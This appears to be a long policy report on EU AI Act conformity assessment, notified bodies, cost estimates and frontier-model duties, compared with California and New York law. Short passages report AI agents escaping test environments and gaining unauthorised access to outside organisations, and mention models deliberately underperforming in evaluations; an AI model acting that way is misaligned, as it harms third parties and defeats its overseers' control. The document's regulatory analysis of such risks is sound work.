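The choice of drafters matters most for prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. It sets out methods for deciding whether a provider's safeguards reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level. The Act does not define "acceptable". If the final standard let the ranking-tool company choose its own limit on the gap between men and women, provided it recorded its reasons, a private committee would have given legal weight to the company's choice, although discrimination law would still apply.

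In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The group had earlier asked the Commission for the affiliations, but officials replied that they held no documents showing them. In its complaint, the group relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and argued that the public should therefore know who writes the standards. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work.

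The European Commission answered that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that the Commission controls the work before, during and after drafting. It writes the request, receives a progress report every six months and decides whether to cite the result. The Commission does not write or vote on the technical content, but seven of its officials observe JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

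The European Ombudsman largely accepted this defence. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

Consumer groups and trade unions take part in standard-setting. ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The committee surveyed its 195 members and observers in 2025 and received 146 replies, but ETUC cautions that the replies may not be representative. Attendance is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to work on a draft full-time, which a small charity usually can't do.

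Defenders of the system reasonably point out that most of the technical knowledge needed to write standards is in industry. Officials could write the rules themselves as common specifications, but they would need much of the same knowledge. Without any standard, each provider would decide alone what risk is acceptable, which would give private companies even more freedom.

The Commission's review is a strong safeguard where the Act sets a requirement to check the standard against. If a draft on human oversight omitted the ability to stop a system, officials could point to Article 14 and refuse to cite the draft. They have much less basis for judging a method of deciding how much discrimination is acceptable, because the Act does not say. Publishing the experts' affiliations and the reasons for disputed choices would let outsiders challenge those choices before they acquire legal effect, and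 would not slow the drafting much.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

Each member state has a notifying authority, which decides whether an assessor may examine AI systems under the Act. The assessor must be independent of the providers it assesses, of their competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the systems. It may not design or sell such systems, or advise companies on building them. It must have liability insurance, keep confidential information secure, and have permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the law. If it hires outside experts, it must know enough to judge their work.

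Applicants usually prove that they qualify with an accreditation certificate, though the Act also allows other documentary evidence. Jacobs and colleagues explain that every member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private assessors and then monitors them. After the notifying authority approves an applicant, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not.

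These rules keep an assessor from checking its own products or advice, but not from depending on the fees of the providers it examines.

An assessor's designation covers only the kinds of AI that the notifying authority has approved. The European Union added a list of codes in Annex XIV of the Act in 2026. An assessor combines codes from two groups, one for the product law or biometric use and the other for the technology.

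| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products under the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Rule-based systems, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, sound and signals, text, or images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
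| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A notified body for the lung-scan software would need the codes AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for images. If the manufacturer added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the notified body would also need AIH 0301. A body with expertise only in image recognition therefore could not certify a text generator.

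The codes are less precise for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. AIH 0401 groups agents with every emerging technology that has no code of its own, so two assessors with the same code could have different skills. An agent built on a language model also fits the description of generative AI in AIH 0301, so an assessor would be safest with both codes. The Commission can revise the list as the technology changes.

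### The single application and the 2028 deadline

Many future AI assessors already examine lifts, toys or medical devices. The 2026 amendment lets them apply once and be assessed once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if that product law provides for such a procedure. An assessor that works under several product laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act and can reuse documents and certificates from its earlier designations.

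Existing product assessors may examine high-risk AI before they are designated under the Act if their notifying authority has already checked their independence, competence and staffing against the Act's requirements. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

That date could cause trouble because the duties for AI in products don't begin until six months later, on 2 August 2028. The article sets a deadline for applying, whereas the recitals describe an 18-month power to assess, starting on 27 July 2026. An assessor that applies in January 2028 may still be waiting for a decision in August. The text doesn't make clear whether it can continue to assess AI in the meantime, so manufacturers would be wise to ask before they sign a contract.

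### How many notified bodies are there?

The Commission lists designated assessors in a public database, NANDO. At the end of 2025 it listed none for the AI Act, although the rules on designation had applied since August. National arrangements for conformity assessment were still behind schedule in mid-2026. The number of designated assessors in December is uncertain but probably small.

Experience with medical devices suggests the same. Assessors could apply for designation under the Medical Devices Regulation from 26 November 2017, and the first was designated in January 2019, 14 months later. An AI assessor that applied in August 2025 and waited as long would have received designation in October 2026. Most applicants probably could not have applied that early, because many member states had not yet set up the authorities to receive applications.

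The shortage of notified bodies will affect fewer providers than the size of the AI market suggests, because most Annex III systems never need one. The amendment also makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems that need outside approval and fall under the AI Office's supervision. But even a designated assessor with the right codes and four machine-learning specialists can examine only a few systems at a time.

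Inconsistent assessments are also a problem while assessors have little experience. A planned standard, prEN 18285, would specify the evidence needed for each requirement and guide notified bodies on how deeply to audit and how to choose samples, according to *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the German technical association VDE. Two notified bodies examining the stadium's face-recognition system would then start from the same evidence, even if they disagreed about how many false alerts were acceptable.

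### The PIP breast implants

Medical devices offer the best test of this model because private notified bodies have certified them for decades. The best-known failure involved the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its CE-marked breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents.

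The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Under the directive then in force, it had to examine the design documents, approve PIP's quality system and inspect the company periodically to check that PIP followed it. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted deceiving the inspectors, and a French court convicted him of fraud.

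Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to find out whether it did.

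Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found PIP's assessor, TÜV Rheinland, negligent in a case brought by other women. Both courts accepted that PIP had committed the fraud, but they disagreed about how suspicious TÜV Rheinland should have been.

The certificate was therefore much weaker evidence about the implants surgeons received than about the documents and procedures PIP had shown to TÜV Rheinland. To address this weakness, the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During that visit, they must test samples of the product or of material from the production process.

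The AI Act sometimes requires a notified body to run its own tests, but Annex VII does not require unannounced visits or a minimum number of audits. Like the breast implant maker PIP, an AI provider could deceive its assessor, in this case by showing it one model and running another for customers. There would be no delivery notes to reveal the switch.

A notified body could reduce that risk by recording a cryptographic hash of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then compare that hash with the hash of the version customers use. This would be cheap for software installed in a hospital or a stadium. It would be harder for a service that runs on the provider's own computers, because the assessor would need reliable access to the live system.

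### Stricter rules and longer queues

The 2017 regulation also set tougher conditions for becoming a notified body, required more clinical evidence and moved many devices into higher risk classes. Assessors therefore had more work while they were having to requalify. In January 2023 the Commission counted 36 notified bodies under the regulation. According to its proposal to extend the deadlines, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and received 1,990 certificates. Almost 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024.

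The industry association MedTech Europe reported in a 2022 survey that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. Its members had a reason to emphasise delays because they wanted relief from the rules, but the Commission's figures also show a large backlog. The assessors were only partly to blame, because many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files.

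Legislators responded in March 2023 by giving manufacturers more time, until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for many others. Patients kept access to existing products, but many of these stayed on sale longer without meeting the new requirements. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties involves the same trade-off.

Duties for AI in medical devices begin in August 2028, between the two deadlines for moving older devices to the 2017 regulation. Many of the same notified bodies will have to assess devices under both sets of rules. A manufacturer of scan-reading software with a sound product and a complete file could still wait a year because its assessor is busy reviewing pacemakers.

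PIP is a good reason for strict assessment, which needs proper preparation to avoid more queues. The Commission could start publishing quarterly figures now on the number of applications, decisions and assessors for each code. It would then know well before August 2028 if there were too few assessors for image-reading AI, for example, and member states could prioritise applications in that area.

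### Where the cost estimates come from

Most figures for the cost of the AI Act go back to a single 2021 study. Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute, wrote it with two consultancies to support the Commission's impact assessment. They assumed an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop, estimated how long each new task would take and multiplied that time by typical wages.

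A company with none of the required measures in place would spend an estimated €29,277 per system to meet five sets of requirements, or about 17% of the development cost.

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

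A new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. An outside examination of one AI system would add about €16,800 to €23,000.

In its own impact assessment of April 2021, the Commission estimated much lower costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 for conformity assessment. The estimates were lower mainly because the Commission assumed that companies would do much of the work anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that already tests its credit models under financial rules, but less convincing for a start-up that has never documented its training data.

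The highest well-known estimate came from Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation. His *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years. He also calculated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, close to the CEPS study's highest set-up cost for a quality system plus one year of maintenance.

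Renda and two CEPS colleagues, Moritz Laurer and Timothy Yeung, disputed this use of their numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They objected that the €31 billion figure applied the 17% to AI spending in general, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. They added that the 17% was a maximum for companies that had taken none of the required measures. Both criticisms are sound, but they weaken the €400,000 figure much less, because a small company that sells a high-risk system and has no quality management could plausibly face a bill of that size.

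| Estimate | Amount | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for conformity assessment | The company already does much of the work |
| CEPS study | €29,277 per system | The company does none of it |
| CEPS study | €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year | The company has no quality management system |
| Mueller | €31 billion over five years | The 17% applies to AI spending in general |

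Because of the quality system, the same law can be cheap for one company and expensive for another. At the lower set-up cost, the system would come to €550,000 over five years. A company with ten high-risk products could spread that across them at €55,000 each, while a company with one product would have to recover the whole amount from its customers. The 2026 amendment therefore lets all small and medium-sized companies set up parts of the quality system in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for companies with fewer than ten staff.

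The Commission's newer estimate covers only the savings from the delay, so it can't confirm or correct the 2021 figures for the cost per system. Those figures are also based on the Commission's first draft of the Act, written before legislators changed the requirements and before any standards were available.

Better cost estimates should soon be possible, because companies can now buy EN 18286 and record what it costs to follow. Researchers would need separate results for companies with and without an existing quality system, since that difference accounts for much of the disagreement over the 2021 estimates. They would also need to measure the harm the requirements prevent, which none of the per-system estimates includes.

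## Duties that already apply to frontier models

The EU AI Act gives developers of the most capable AI models a separate set of duties. These have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer needs no certificate or CE mark to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, in the EU, because harmonised standards and notified bodies deal with systems that have a defined use. California has its own law on frontier models, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

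### Why a model is not a high-risk system

The high-risk categories cover AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system, alongside the interface and other software that make it usable. The categories also depend on a system's intended purpose. The same language model can write birthday cards in one product and rank job applicants in another, and the company that sells the ranking product has a high-risk system.

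Assessing each product separately works well for harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in hiring, but badly for dangers that a model brings into every product, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If a hundred companies build products on one model, each will assess its own product, and perhaps none will test the model for those abilities. The EU AI Act calls such dangers systemic risks and makes the model's developer responsible for them.

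### The computation threshold and Article 55

Under Article 51, authorities presume that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

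Developers can calculate this number before training starts, when no one can yet test what the model can do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let newer models do more with less computation. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

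The Commission's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. The experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about five to 15 developers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

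- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

### From framework to acceptance criteria

The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter arranges the four duties in a cycle that begins with a Safety and Security Framework, in which the developer describes how it will assess and limit risks across its models. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The framework must also include an estimate of when the developer will reach the next level of each risk.

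The developer must say who is responsible for managing risk. It can meet this commitment in part by appointing a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. This arrangement is stricter than internal control, which allows a member of the team that built a high-risk system to check it.

Next, the developer identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

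The developer then tests the model. Testers must try to bring out its full ability, using at least the skills and tools that a likely attacker would have, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. The developer must also test whether people can get around its safeguards.

The developer uses the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and later improvements in the model.

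Suppose a developer sets a tier for models that can break into well-defended company networks without human help. It decides that a model reaches the tier by completing 20 of 40 simulated attacks, and sets the limit at 15 to leave a safety margin. Its model first completes 12. When testers give it more computing time and better tools, it completes 17, which is above the limit. The developer must add the safeguards it planned for that tier and repeat the assessment. If it still cannot justify the risk, it must not release the model.

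If the developer had set the tier at 25 attacks with the same margin, the model would have passed with 17. The Code requires the developer to give reasons for its choice but does not specify a number.

### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The developer sends its results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can look at some of the evidence themselves. It is due by release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer first sends an interim version with its main justification.

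Developers must update the report before they release a deliberate change that undermines its conclusions. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The public may see much less, because developers must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. The reference can be a model that has completed the full assessment, or one released before the Code was published in July 2025 if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think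 its risks are unacceptable.

The first exception is reasonable for a cheaper version of an existing model and should not cover a large advance. But a developer could release a slightly stronger model every two months and compare each one with the last, so six minor increases might add up to a major one without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could notice this, because the developer must justify each comparison in its Model Report.

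The second exception applies when a developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer may then release the model without an outside evaluation, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This avoids delays caused by a shortage of evaluators, but it also means that the shortage reduces scrutiny. A biometric provider that needs a notified body, by contrast, must wait until it finds one.

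Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, and developers must give them adequate access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little of all three, and that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means. For example, an evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product may never see what the model can do without its safeguards.

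After release, developers must also give some outside researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many signatories are small companies whose models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

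Developers that have not signed the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show compliance in another way. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, but the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment confirm that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows a harmonised standard therefore has a stronger legal position than a developer that follows the Code. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could give developers the same advantage.

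### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts for an evaluation.

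The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September.

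Accidents during testing soon made the work more urgent. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

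The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed that the office had sent requests but did not name the companies. The first formal proceedings against the two could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

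The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

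The Commission would have a stronger case if the model involved were already on sale. It could also argue that poor containment is evidence of how a developer manages the models it sells. If the exemption applies, the binding duties begin too late to cover accidents during development. Signatories have promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, but the AI Office might not be able to fine them for breaking that promise before release.

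Staffing is another limit. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. If 15 developers each sent two Model Reports a year, 40 people working on nothing else could spend 16 person-months on each of the 30 reports. With 300 reports, they could spend about seven person-weeks on each.

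### How this differs from conformity assessment

| | High-risk system, notified body | High-risk system, internal control | Frontier model under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Articles 9 to 15 | Articles 9 to 15 | Article 55, with risk tiers set by the developer |
| Outside examination before release | Compulsory | None | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Choice of examiner | Usually the provider | Not applicable | The developer |
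| Outcome | Certificate, declaration and CE mark | Declaration and CE mark | Model Report |
| Authority receives the full file | On request | On request | Automatically |
| Power to refuse market entry | The notified body | None | None |

Frontier models get more scrutiny before release than most high-risk systems. A developer that follows the Code must hire outside evaluators and send its reasoning to the AI Office, while a provider of credit-scoring software only has to hand over its file if an authority asks for it. The requirements differ less than this suggests, because both the Code and Article 9 let the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

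A notified body can withhold a certificate that a system needs, but an outside evaluator who finds a frontier model dangerous can only report the finding, and the developer decides whether to proceed. The AI Office can intervene, but it may not receive the full report until the day of release or three weeks later. By then, people may already have misused the model, and if the developer has published the parameters, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

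One argument for leaving the decision with developers at first is that experts still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to escape human control, whereas Articles 9 to 15 set requirements that engineers can document for a known use. Another is that a fixed rule could quickly become outdated, and waiting to write one lets the AI Office learn from many Model Reports first. These arguments support flexible tiers more than they support having no waiting period, because the AI Office could review a report for a few weeks before release without the law setting any threshold.

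### When a frontier model becomes part of a high-risk system

Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking tool builds its next version on a frontier developer's language model. The company is the provider of the high-risk system, so it must carry out the conformity assessment. It can test the finished tool, but it does not know what data the developer trained the model on or when the model will next change.

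Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The provider might ask for results in each language its customers use, a fixed version of the model, and two months' notice before the supplier withdraws that version. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are generally exempt. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

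The provider may have little bargaining power, because a developer with thousands of customers can offer everyone the same contract, and Article 25 protects the developer's trade secrets. If the developer refuses to help, the provider cannot lawfully sell the tool unless it can show through its own tests that the tool complies. The duties in Article 25 are among those postponed until December 2027 for systems like this one.

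A frontier developer that sells its own high-risk system is the provider and has all of a provider's duties. If the system needs outside assessment, Article 75(1e), which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, may make the AI Office responsible for arranging it. The AI Office must assign the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The developer pays the notified body, but because the Commission assigns the work, the developer appears to have less freedom to choose a lenient one.

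The article will apply to very few systems. It covers only systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office does not supervise such systems when they belong to regulated products, so the only ones that could need a notified body are biometric systems, and only if the developer has not fully applied harmonised standards.

| System a frontier developer builds on its own model | Who assesses it before sale |
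|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Nobody, because it is not high-risk |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | The developer |
| Safety control for a water supply | The developer |
| Diagnostic software in a higher device class | A notified body, under medical device law |
| Tool that detects shoppers' emotions, with no standards to follow | A notified body, arranged by the AI Office |

If another company bought the developer's model and built the emotion-recognition tool, Article 75(1e) would generally not apply. A notified body would still have to assess the tool, but the company would choose that body itself. In either case, the notified body would not have to test whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

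### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, so the model with 200 billion parameters would not be covered. Its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must explain in a published framework how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office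 regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may never reach the market.

Nobody has to verify these documents before release. The state attorney general can sue a developer that makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. This makes published promises legally enforceable, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Journalists and researchers can compare the framework with the developer's conduct, but they cannot see the tests that a summary describes.

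Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. New York also sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents.

| | EU, with the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
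| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Published | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and release report | Framework and release report |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Compulsory, with two exceptions | Voluntary, but developers must disclose it | Voluntary, but developers must disclose it |
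| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's maximum fine would be €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. California's $1 million maximum would be a minor expense for the same company, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

Developers cannot yet rely on a single national rule, but federal law could still replace the state rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The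 bill proposes fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

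OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already accepted more detailed commitments on outside testing when they signed the EU's Code. Shared alerts could be more useful, because a developer that learns how a competitor's agent escaped can check its own test environment for the same weakness. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so it does not commit Google to share what it learned from the Gemini incident.

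## How a conformity assessment for frontier models could be designed

Under the EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California and New York, a frontier developer decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. A conformity assessment would require the developer to show that the model meets a legal requirement before going ahead. Legislators would have to settle which models the duty covers, when it begins, what a model must achieve, what evidence the developer must provide, who checks that evidence, who decides on approval and when an approval lapses. Researchers and politicians have answered these questions in very different ways, and two of the most demanding proposals appeared in the US Congress in early December 2026.

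### Which models to cover

The simplest test is the amount of computation used in training. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California also uses. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If developers learned to produce the same dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computation, their models would not be covered until Congress did so. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU threshold on its own authority.

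OpenAI has asked Congress for rules based on capability instead (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Such rules address the danger directly but cannot take effect before training. Duties could also vary with the developer's size, as they would have under the original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That spares small companies but could miss one with a dangerous model.

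*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps the number of covered models small as the field advances. In a law, however, it would exempt a model from scrutiny once it fell more than a year behind, even though the model could still help with a cyberattack as well as before.

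A law could combine two of these tests. The amount of computation would determine who must notify the regulator before training, and a short set of capability tests would then determine which models need the full assessment. The developer of a large model that only forecasts the weather would have to notify the regulator, but the model would not need the full assessment.

### Models that never reach the market

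European conformity assessment takes place before a product enters the market or goes into service. That works for a lift, which endangers few people until it carries passengers, but a frontier model can do damage while only its developer is using it. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

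Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

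If companies kept their strongest models in-house, an assessment triggered by release would examine only the weaker ones. A developer refused approval for a dangerous model could still use it internally to write code or help train its successor. A company might even choose to keep a model private rather than spend months making it safe enough to pass.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly shares this gap because it defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment does not cover internal use. Developers would still have to take part in government testing and hand over information on request, and a company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. The government could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model but could not use the ban to stop the company from running it.

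Some proposals would start the assessment earlier. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of frontier models, would require developers to get authorisation before training. They would submit details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of its abilities and proof of agreed security measures. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

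| Trigger | What an assessor can examine | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Plans, security, forecasts, results from smaller models | Very little |
| First internal use | The trained model and the limits on what staff may do with it | Accidents during training and testing |
| Release | The finished product and its safeguards | Theft, misuse or escape during internal use |

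First internal use is the best point for the main assessment, when the model exists but has not yet been used for real tasks. The law would have to define first internal use carefully, because developers constantly run unfinished versions to test them. It could begin when staff use the model for anything except testing in a closed environment, for example to write the company's software or act on the internet. A lighter check before training could cover security, and a further check before release could cover the safeguards that customers will encounter.

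### What a model would have to achieve

Some proposals set no requirement for the model itself. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, would make evaluation compulsory, but this is not a conformity assessment because the model cannot fail it. A developer that cooperates with the tests may release its model whatever the results. The fine for not cooperating would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would mainly produce information, including a plan for permanent federal oversight that the Secretary of Energy must send to Congress within 360 days. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supporter's analysis, welcomes the bill as a foundation for later regulation.

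*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements for each model during training, with an experiment for each requirement. The developer would know what it had to prove, but dangers missing from the list would go unexamined. *Certified Safe* names writing a specific and comprehensive list as one of the five main challenges for its plan.

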